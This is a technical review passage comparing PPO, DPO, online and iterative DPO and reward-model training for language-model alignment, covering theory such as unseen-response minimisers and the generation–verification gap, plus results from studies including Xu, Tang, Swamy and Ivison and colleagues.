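A larger batch makes each update less noisy, which matters most when successes are rare. If a policy writes a correct program in 2% of its attempts, a batch of 64 attempts contains no correct program about 27% of the time. A batch of 512 contains about ten on average and almost always contains at least one. Increasing the batch size probably stops helping at some point, since Lin and colleagues found that training with a batch of 2,048 was unstable in their own runs.

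The last change lets the reference model follow the policy slowly. After each update, the program moves the reference model's parameters a little towards the policy's:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

With α = 0.99, for example, the reference model trails a steadily moving policy by about 100 updates. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy moves, but no longer how far it gets from the SFT model. A policy that has to change a lot to solve harder problems can therefore keep improving without an ever-growing penalty. This is fairly safe when test cases provide the reward, but it weakens the main protection against overoptimisation when the reward model is learned, so the gain on APPS is a poor reason to copy the setting for chat. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also uses a moving average of this kind as the anchor for reinforcement learning.

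The changes were cumulative, so the table can't show what effect a large batch or a moving reference model would have had without normalisation.

The same changes hardly mattered on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data about helpfulness and harmlessness. Baseline PPO scored 0.706, and the full recipe scored 0.718. A team that tuned PPO only on chat could have concluded that these settings were unimportant, and then ruined a programming model by training it with the same code. The reward may explain the difference, since a reward model gives a graded score to every response, while most programs for a difficult problem fail. But the two experiments differed in both data and reward, so they can't isolate the cause.

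### Responses that appear in no preference pair

Xu and colleagues also argued that DPO has a weakness that tuning can't remove. Their Theorem 4.1 states that any policy one could get by fitting a reward model to a preference dataset and optimising that reward with PPO also minimises the DPO loss. By the same theorem, the DPO loss has other minimisers that PPO would never reach.

The proof uses an example with three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset contains a single preference pair, in which A is preferred to B.

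| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Policy from PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The reference model gives A and B the same probability, so these cancel and the DPO loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}\right)$$

DPO's loss falls to zero as the probability of B goes to zero. C appears nowhere in the formula, so a policy that writes C 90% of the time can have the same loss as one that always writes A. PPO's KL penalty covers every response the policy might write. Since the reference model never writes C, any chance of writing it makes the penalty infinite, so PPO puts all the probability on A.

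The zero in the first row is unrealistic. A language model turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives exactly zero. So suppose the reference model writes C once in a million times. Nothing changes for DPO, because C is still missing from the loss. For PPO, the formula for the optimal policy now gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(C)}{\pi^*(A)} = 2 \times 10^{-6} \times e^{(R(C)-R(A))/\beta}$$

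With β = 0.05, C becomes as likely as A once the reward model scores it 0.66 higher than A. The reward model's training comparisons don't include C either, so the data do not rule out an error of that size. PPO still has an advantage because it penalises moving towards C, while DPO does not. But how well the penalty works depends on how the reward model scores responses unlike its training data, which the theorem does not address.

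Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, criticise the example on other grounds. The example lets the reward implied by DPO's policy be wrong by any amount, and it assumes that people always prefer A to B, which requires an infinite difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model. The paper gives a stricter version in which the implied reward is almost right for both responses that the reference model covers.

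Suppose the best policy gives those two responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, β is 0.1, and DPO's implied reward is too low by 0.01 on each. Each probability then shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$, to 0.543 and 0.362. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the missing 0.095 goes to the third response, which the reference model never writes. This makes the KL divergence infinite, even though DPO has learned the covered responses very accurately.

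Song and colleagues concede that a reward model with unlimited scores could break PPO in the same way. If all scores lie between −R′ and R′, however, the KL divergence of PPO's optimal policy is at most 2R′/β. This assumption is reasonable because developers often clip or normalise rewards, but the limit is loose. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.05, it is 40, not far below the KL divergence of 50 that one of Huang and colleagues' collapsed summarisation runs reached.

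This stricter version still uses a zero, but Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) don't need one in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that the reference model gives every response some probability, that each response appears in only one pair, and that the policy can set each probability freely. Any policy then minimises the DPO loss if it never writes a rejected response and gives each preferred response some probability, however tiny. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on responses outside the dataset. A larger β slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't change the endpoint.

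Xu and colleagues were right about what the DPO loss permits, with or without the zero, but training may not produce everything the loss permits. A neural network can't set each response's probability freely, since an update for one response also changes similar ones, and developers stop training long before the loss reaches zero. In a toy test with four prompts and four responses each, *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that DPO shifted probability to the unseen responses, most clearly on two of the prompts.

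Such a shift can even be useful. If both responses in every pair are mediocre, a good policy should move away from both, and Song and colleagues give an example in which shared parameters let DPO find a better response that the dataset lacks. But shared parameters can also cause errors. In an example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO can learn the wrong preference even with unlimited data, exact optimisation and pairs that cover all the responses. The result depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

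### Results on safety, dialogue and programming contests

Xu and colleagues' experiments on SafeRLHF, a dataset in which labellers judged helpfulness and safety separately, illustrate this argument in practice. DPO did poorly when it started from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset whose responses looked unlike those in the preference pairs. Further fine-tuning on the safe responses from the preference data, before DPO, made the model much safer. PPO did better still, with responses that were nearly all safe and also more helpful. PPO also scored higher than DPO on HH-RLHF, at 0.718.

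PPO and DPO differed most on CodeContest, a set of programming competition problems. Under the 10@1k measure, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem and submits ten of them. PPO with a 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of the problems, and DPO solved 0%. AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter system that DeepMind published in 2022, solved 16.4%, but this comparison is weak evidence for PPO because the two systems started from different pretrained models.

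A score of zero means that DPO removed skills the model already had. A known weakness of the DPO loss may have contributed. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one, especially when the two are nearly the same. A correct program and a faulty one may differ by only a few characters. If training lowers the log-probability of the correct program by 20 and that of the faulty one by 60, then with β = 0.1 the loss on this pair drops from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the correct program has become almost 500 million times less likely.

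With a 7-billion-parameter model on APPS, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems and SFT solved 30.0%. This is an exception to Xu and colleagues' claim that PPO surpasses other alignment methods in all cases, if SFT counts as one. The 0.6-point gap is small enough to be noise, but the same recipe gained 5.8 points over SFT in the ablation, where the SFT model was stronger. PPO can only reinforce correct programs that the policy writes, so it may have fewer to reinforce when the model is weaker.

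The coding results also support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. As with Yuan and colleagues' mathematics problems, the policy had little chance to exploit the reward, so these results do not show how tuned PPO performs with a learned reward model. Xu and colleagues did not examine how reward models are trained. Only the dialogue and safety experiments bear on the classic form of RLHF, and tuning barely changed PPO's score on HH-RLHF.

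### Giving DPO fresh responses

PPO had another advantage in these comparisons because it learned from its own latest responses, while DPO learned from a fixed dataset. *Iterative DPO* removes much of this difference. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model or a set of tests ranks them, and the best and worst form new preference pairs. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the cycle repeats. Iterative DPO collects new pairs because a dataset collected in advance can rarely cover the responses that a strong model will write, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains.

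Iterative DPO improved on ordinary DPO in all three of Xu and colleagues' settings. On SafeRLHF it was about as safe as PPO, though less helpful. On HH-RLHF it closed part of the gap with PPO. On CodeContest it solved a few problems but stayed far behind PPO. It is also more complex than ordinary DPO because it needs a source of scores and has to generate responses during training.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied the freshness of the responses more directly. At Meta, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generates responses to the latest parameters. In offline DPO they never updated it, so all the responses came from the starting model. In online DPO they updated it after every step, and in the semi-online runs in the table, every ten steps. A learned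 reward model scored the responses to chat prompts, and two versions of GPT-4 judged the results.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 (% wins) | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO fell well behind every method that used fresher responses. Online DPO and GRPO were close, and which scored higher on Arena-Hard depended on the judge. On mathematics problems with automatic checks, offline DPO reached 53.7% on the Math500 test, while the methods that used fresher responses all scored between 57% and 59%. Updating the generating model only every 100 steps was enough to reach that range.

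Much of PPO's lead over ordinary DPO in the Tsinghua comparison probably came from training on responses from the current model, which is also possible with a DPO loss. However, Lanchantin and colleagues did not run PPO with a value model, and their mathematics results can't explain why iterative DPO did so badly on CodeContest.

*Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) disputes that DPO is unsuitable for programming. It argues that the rewards in earlier PPO work were too coarse, and it builds preference pairs by running the model's programs. Pairs from the model's current output worked better than pairs from elsewhere. DPO's 0% on CodeContest is therefore best read as a failure of one DPO setup.

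### Later comparisons

Later results for PPO with a learned reward model are mixed. Ivison and colleagues held the preference data fixed and found that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. The Bielik team, who developed a Polish language model, tried PPO with a reward model and reported no improvement over their DPO approach.

DPO also beat PPO in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). There the policy began to write responses unlike the reward model's training data, and the reward model overrated them, as with response C above. A modified reinforcement learning method that guards against such responses did better than DPO. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that DPO suffers because it cannot explore, but also shows that exploration helps only while the reward model's scores are reliable.

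*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) found PPO weak on dialogue too, and partly attributes this to the Bradley–Terry model describing people's preferences poorly. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version of the paper's own method used the same preference model and won 57% of comparisons against PPO. Researchers who propose a new method also have less reason to spend weeks tuning the old one, and Xu and colleagues' ablation shows how much an untuned baseline can mislead.

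Larger benchmarks should help with this, but they cover PPO in less depth. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) searched over hyperparameters for each algorithm they tested. PPO is not on their list of consistent top performers, which contains DPO, its variant IPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

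In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen 2.5 models, with identical code for everything but the loss. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO scored highest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 58.0% against 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. The spread between five of the methods shrank from 19.3 points on GSM8K to about half a point on the harder MATH problems, which suggests that a method's lead on one test can vanish on another, even within mathematics.

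Li also reports that rankings reversed at 7 billion parameters, where a DPO variant called SimPO went from worst to best. The main results include no GRPO run at that size and no PPO run at any size, so the reversal covers only SFT and offline methods. The experiment doesn't show whether online training keeps its lead in larger models.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends DPO when the preference data are diverse and of high quality, and PPO when the data cover too little and the policy has to explore. This rule fits the results on CodeContest and at Meta, but it leaves out reward model quality, which decided the outcome in the overoptimisation experiments.

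Practice has since split in a similar way. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted approach for training on preferences. For mathematics and code with automatic checks, many developers have moved to GRPO and related methods, and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) cites problems with value models as one reason. Some developers use both kinds of method in sequence. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) describes a small model trained first with DPO and then with reinforcement learning using automatic checks, because DPO could learn only from its fixed dataset.

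## Whether a separate reward model can add anything to likelihood training

PPO's wins over DPO are hard to explain in theory. In the classic pipeline, the reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO uses directly. PPO also trains on new responses, but the reward model, not a person, scores them, and everything it captures about people's preferences comes from the original pairs.

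The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this objection precise. If a program computes a reward model from the labelled pairs, and then a policy from the reward model without using the labels again, the policy can't contain more information about people's preferences than the reward model, which can't contain more than the pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, therefore asked why the two-stage method would ever do better.

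### When both routes reach the same policy

Reward model training and DPO are both maximum likelihood methods, so they select the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. DPO computes the score from the policy itself, as β log(π/π_ref), rather than from a separate model.

Swamy and colleagues begin with a simpler case that has no reference model and no β, so DPO's score is just log π(y | x). They assume that the reward model can represent exactly the same score functions as the policy, and that every training stage finds its exact optimum. An entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. The proof has four steps:

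1. Reward model training and direct training minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function. If direct training finds the policy π̂, the learned reward is R̂(x, y) = log π̂(y | x).
2. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average of R̂ plus the entropy, which is the average of −log π.
3. Substituting the formula for R̂ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

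4. This quantity is largest when π equals π̂, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct training had already found.

The proof works for any number of pairs and any choice of responses. If several policies fit the pairs equally well, the two methods have the same set of solutions. Provided the reference model gives every response some probability, this set includes the extra DPO solutions in Xu and colleagues' theorem, because each one matches a reward model that fits the pairs but overrates unseen responses.

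A second theorem adds the reference model back, under one more assumption, that the network can represent the policy with the lowest DPO loss among all possible policies. The same substitution then turns the KL-penalised objective into −KL(π ‖ π_DPO).

### The gap in controlled experiments

Swamy and colleagues then tried to match these assumptions in practice. They trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same pairs, and the reward model had only one extra linear layer.

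They used the DPO loss for both methods. The online version was a single round of iterative DPO, with 25 summaries of each post for the reward model to rank. The policy generated all its summaries before this round of training, so even the online version did not sample continuously.

Online training still achieved a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the number of preference pairs changed. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels. PPO's clipping and value model can't explain these gains, because the experiments used neither.

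The team considered five explanations before settling on a sixth:

- **Samples from the current policy are more informative.** Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model, which labels these samples, learned only from the old pairs.
- **DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model.** This may contribute, but both methods used the same loss and the same β.
- **Extra samples make optimisation easier, even if they contain no new information.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.
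- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** The team built a narrower dataset from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o's labels. Online training still improved the offline DPO policy.
- **Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses.** They did, but they were also better on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and the reason for that was still unclear.

The experiment with the narrower dataset also provides some evidence for the first explanation. Online training that started from the SFT model only roughly matched offline DPO. The usual gap disappeared when the offline pairs came from the model that the team was training.

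### Judging can be simpler than writing

The sixth explanation, which Swamy and colleagues favour, is the *generation–verification gap*, meaning that checking a good answer can be simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, checking a route only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to know the right direction at every junction.

Neural networks often learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, the reward model can learn that rule from a limited number of pairs, even if it is as large as the policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, while DPO searches among all policies. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because both methods have the same information and the two-stage method's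 advantage comes from a useful bias towards simple rewards.

The difference appears in individual token probabilities. Suppose a summary gets a reward of 1 if it mentions the writer's question and 0 otherwise, and β is 1. The reference model mentions the question half the time after one opening word, but only 10% of the time after another. The optimal policy multiplies each word's reference probability by the average of $e^R$ over the reference model's continuations. This average is 0.5e + 0.5, about 1.86, for the first word and 0.1e + 0.9, about 1.17, for the second, so the odds of the first word relative to the second should rise by a factor of 1.59. The reward model only has to check whether the question appears, while DPO has to learn adjustments like this one for every position, and they depend on what the reference model usually writes next.

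Swamy and colleagues found some evidence that summaries are easy to judge. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of N summaries almost as well as models of the policy's size, and larger ones brought no clear improvement.

They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, and ran two tests. In the first, they asked for two-word summaries, limited to 5 tokens instead of 53, and a round of online training improved the offline DPO policy's win rate by only about 1 point. In the second, they replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Predicting this score with a reward model would require knowing the human-written summary of every post. Online training brought no improvement here, but a second pass of offline DPO raised the score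 slightly, which shows that the policy could still improve.

Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations fit too. There are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of them. The team also sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model's outputs more alike, so the best and worst of 25 short summaries may have been nearly the same. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model may have been poor. If so, the failure of online training there would not show that the generation–verification gap causes its success elsewhere.

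The constant gap of 10 to 12 points is also a problem for the theory, which predicts that it will vanish with enough data. Swamy and colleagues reply that the dataset is probably far too small for that. This may be true, but it makes the explanation harder to test.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example of the supposed saving in data. The true reward depends on only k of d features, and both methods learn from n preference pairs. The reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d/n, because the optimal token probabilities depend on many more features than the reward does. With d = 1,000 and k = 50, k log d is about 345, so the reward model's error would be about a third of DPO's if the constants were equal.

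But the better rate requires a method that restricts the reward model to k features, which is hard to compute at scale. The practical method that Shi and colleagues analyse has a weaker guarantee, which doesn't show an advantage over DPO at the dataset sizes where their lower limit on DPO's error applies. Their experiments are closer to normal practice. With 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset and a 774-million-parameter model, ordinary reward models learned the preferences better than DPO, especially with few pairs.

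### DeepMind's case for fresh samples

A year before Swamy and colleagues, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. A preference model takes two responses at once and predicts which is better. The team used one with 11 billion parameters in place of people to relabel four public datasets, then trained smaller preference models and policies on the new labels.

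All the main runs used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. The team compared policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, so that a method couldn't do better just by moving further from that model. Online training generally did better at a given divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The table lists the explanations they tested.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
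|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Save all the data from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena conversations |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at classifying pairs | Compare policies' accuracy with their win rates | Preference models were more accurate, but a policy's accuracy did not predict its win rate |
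| The loss, which contrasts two responses, is at fault | Train only on the better response in each pair | The gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The policy is too small | Increase it from 770 million to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. When the team trained offline on the saved data in their original order, they reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected. Shuffling keeps every prompt, response and label, but the policy no longer sees each pair when it is likely to write those responses. Much of the benefit of online data therefore seems to come from when the policy sees each pair.

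Further tests with new datasets supported this. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, where training starts, than when both came from later and better policies. Of the explanations Tang and colleagues examined, the best supported was training on responses close to the current policy's own. Coverage also mattered in some settings. With the loss that uses only the better response, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, and in two of three tasks larger policies made better use of shuffled data.

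Swamy and colleagues' information argument doesn't rule out a benefit from a separate reward model. The data processing inequality limits how much information the labels can provide, but not how much of it a training run uses. In principle, one could compute the best policy from a reward model without sampling. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible 53-token summaries, so a practical method has to choose which ones to score. Sampling from the policy concentrates the scoring on responses that the policy is likely to generate.

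The samples can be slightly out of date. Tang and colleagues found that a little shuffling did no harm, which agrees with the semi-online results of Lanchantin and colleagues. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang and Chen, 2026) develops a theory of REINFORCE for when the policy takes several gradient steps between rounds of sampling.

In later work with larger models, the gap also narrowed with size but did not close. In *Aletheia* (2026), a paper on training models to evaluate code, GRPO's lead over DPO on a best-of-N test fell from 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 at 14 billion.

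### Judging without being able to write

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implied scores need not be less accurate because DPO must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The paper uses Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find.

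They trained Pythia 1B both as an ordinary reward model and with a DPO-style score. On new networks, the ordinary reward model picked the correct route 98.0% of the time and the DPO-style model 99.3%, yet the DPO-style model never generated a correct route itself. This can happen because its score measures a change in probability. If training raises the probability of a correct route from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹, the route's score rises by β log 10, which may be enough to rank it first, but the model will still almost never write it.

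Razin and colleagues blame DPO's weaker scores on its sensitivity to particular words. In one experiment, they trained ordinary reward models and DPO-style models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both were always right on the original wording. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were still always right, while the DPO-style models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Raising the probability of one way of agreeing had apparently lowered the probability of others. In tests on real preference data, ordinary reward models coped better with paraphrases and translations, but DPO-style models did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

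This weakens the generation–verification gap as an explanation of why DPO's scores are less accurate. It doesn't refute the claim that good policies are harder to learn, since a policy that recognises correct routes but never writes one is still a bad policy. PPO couldn't solve the route problem from that starting point either, because it would have no correct routes to reinforce. Tang and colleagues found a milder mismatch between classifying responses and writing them. Their offline policies classified 60–70% of the original pairs correctly and their online policies less than about half, but the online policies wrote better responses.

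### When PPO should lose its edge

These arguments imply that PPO's advantage depends on conditions that we can write down. Let J(π) be a policy's true quality minus its KL penalty, and let Ĵ(π) be the same quantity with the reward model's score R̂ in place of the true reward R\*. The KL terms are identical, so

$$J(\pi_{\text{PPO}}) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = \big[\hat J(\pi_{\text{PPO}}) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\big] - \big[\mathbb{E}_{\text{PPO}}(\hat R - R^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{DPO}}(\hat R - R^*)\big]$$

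PPO's true lead over DPO is its lead in reward model score minus the extra amount by which the reward model overrates PPO's responses. If PPO scores 0.5 higher, but the reward model overrates its responses by 0.6 and DPO's by 0.2, the true lead is only 0.1.

If the reward model is no easier to learn than the policy, training it may produce the same score function that DPO's policy implies. DPO's policy then already maximises Ĵ, so PPO cannot have a positive lead as measured by the reward model. If the reward model generalises badly, overoptimisation makes the subtracted term grow, because PPO's training favours responses that R̂ overrates, while DPO never uses R̂. Poor optimisation shrinks PPO's lead as measured by the reward model, and an unstable run can make it negative, as with Xu and colleagues' untuned PPO on programming problems.

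Shi and colleagues compare DPO with a reward model followed by ideal reinforcement learning. They add that, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the networks may be unable to represent the right answer.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Tie | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win; a tie if both have the same limits |

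If only the policy is limited, online DPO may also fail to catch up with two-stage training. When both models have the same limits, online DPO can beat the other two methods. Shi and colleagues reproduced the main patterns with GPT-2 Large by freezing parts of the policy or the reward model, though the experiments were small.

In practice, the policy and reward model often differ in size. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as its reward model. A weak reward model may also explain some of DPO's early success. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO beat PPO when they introduced it. Shi and colleagues point out that in one of those comparisons, PPO's reward model was built from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes over the data.

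## Better reward models and new prompts on the same data: the Allen Institute study

If a weak reward model can erase PPO's advantage over DPO, a stronger one should increase it. Ivison and colleagues tested this in 2024. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time (the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model or the prompts for PPO) and evaluated the resulting policy. Most earlier work on reward models had evaluated only the reward models themselves.

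They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Meta's Llama 2, and used 11 benchmarks in six categories.

| Category | Benchmarks | Weight of each benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | MMLU (exam questions) | 1/6 |
| Reasoning | GSM8K (school mathematics), Big Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 1/12 |
| Coding | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | 1/12 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 1/6 |
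| Safety | ToxiGen (prompts that invite toxic text), XSTest (refusing unsafe requests but not safe ones) | 1/12 |
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval 1 and 2 (GPT-4 compares responses), IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | 1/18 |

The overall score is the average of the six categories, so a gain of five points on GSM8K adds about 0.4 to it. The SFT model scored 56.8.

### Data first, then the algorithm

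Ivison and colleagues began by training the model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. Scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and three datasets left the model worse than before. The worst was a 2024 collection of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. Training on it cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the volunteers often preferred the more toxic response. Factual knowledge barely changed with any dataset.

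The best dataset was UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 preference pairs. Its responses come from 17 models of very different strength and were rated by GPT-4. Choosing the preferred response by GPT-4's average rating on separate qualities, such as helpfulness, gave a score of 61.0, compared with 60.3 when using a single overall rating.

Response quality seemed to matter less than label quality. In each run, the team trained on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts with responses from only the strongest, middling or weakest models. The scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively, so better responses brought no visible benefit.

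They then compared DPO and PPO on five datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. PPO's reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO, and PPO trained on the same prompts.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

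PPO won on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Ivison and colleagues describe the lead as statistically significant, and the five differences in the table narrowly pass a paired t-test, with t = 3.0 against a threshold of 2.78.

Better data made a larger difference. Moving from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback raised DPO's score by 3.2 points and PPO's by 4.3. *RLHF roundup*, an Interconnects newsletter post by study co-author Nathan Lambert, reports that DPO on the full HH-RLHF data added 1.3 points to the SFT score, switching to UltraFeedback added another 2.9, and switching to PPO added another 1.2. Lambert had heard in private conversations that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5%, but the team did not manage to reproduce this.

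The small average lead hides larger differences between categories. The next table averages each category over the five datasets.

| Category | SFT | DPO | PPO | PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.3 | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 | +1.3 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 | +2.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 62.4 | 59.9 | −2.5 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 87.6 | 89.8 | +2.3 |
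| Instruction following | 44.2 | 49.1 | 49.2 | +0.1 |

More than half of PPO's lead over DPO in coding arises because DPO lowered coding scores and PPO did not. On Nectar, for example, DPO lowered the score from 45.1 to 39.0, while PPO left it at 45.6. PPO's lead in safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where the safety score fell to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. PPO trails in truthfulness mostly because of Nectar, where DPO gained 11.5 points over SFT and PPO gained 3.5.

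This may be because PPO, with the settings used here, stayed closer to the SFT model, so training on each dataset changed it less, for better or worse. The UltraFeedback results don't fit this explanation well, because PPO gained more than DPO in most categories on that dataset. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did for online and offline training, would test the explanation directly.

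The reasoning scores may have a separate cause. Models trained with PPO were far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, even without worked examples in the prompt.

### Four reward models

Ivison and colleagues next kept PPO and the UltraFeedback prompts but changed the reward model. Starting from Tülu 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, they trained one reward model of each size on UltraFeedback alone and another on a mix of about 260,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, StackExchange, HH-RLHF, Nectar and two smaller datasets.

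The team evaluated each reward model in three ways. RewardBench measures accuracy on preference pairs about chat, safety and reasoning. In the best-of-16 test, all four reward models chose from the same 16 SFT model responses to each benchmark question, so any difference in results came from the reward models' scores. Finally, the team trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO against each reward model.

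| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16, average | PPO, GSM8K | PPO, AlpacaEval 2 | PPO, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The best-of-16 average covers only the eight benchmarks that require a written answer. The SFT model scores about 51 on these, so this column can't be compared with the last one.

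The mixed data raised the 13B reward model's accuracy by almost 19 points, but the policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6. The fall may be noise, since an appendix to the paper gives 61.7 for a PPO run with the same setup as the 62.2 run, which shows that two such runs can differ by half a point. The lack of any improvement after such a large gain in accuracy is much harder to dismiss.

Part of the explanation may be that the reward model's accuracy rose on safety, where the policy had little left to improve on these benchmarks. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs went from 52.2%, barely better than guessing, to 85.9%, but the policy trained with the weaker reward model already scored 91.8 on safety, the same as the SFT model. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, which affects how fast PPO can learn.

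The 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave the best policy, with an overall score of 62.8. This was 0.6 points higher than the policy trained with the small UltraFeedback reward model. About 0.4 points of that improvement came from a five-point increase on GSM8K, and most other results barely changed.

Best-of-16 ranked the reward models more usefully than RewardBench did, but it also failed to predict PPO results on individual skills. Of the four, the 70B reward model trained on mixed data was the best at picking correct GSM8K answers, at 67.5%. After PPO, its policy solved only 51.5% of the problems. On AlpacaEval 2, the same reward model had the lowest best-of-16 win rate of the four, 19.0%, but its policy had the highest win rate after PPO, 31.6%.

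In best-of-16, the reward model scores the SFT model's answers to the benchmark questions, while in PPO it scores the changing policy's answers to UltraFeedback's general prompts. Its ability to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems is therefore of little use in PPO if few of the training prompts contain such problems.

More data did not help the 70B reward model much. Its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which are mostly about code, fell from 74.8% to 65.9%. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the larger model fitted noise in the StackExchange data.

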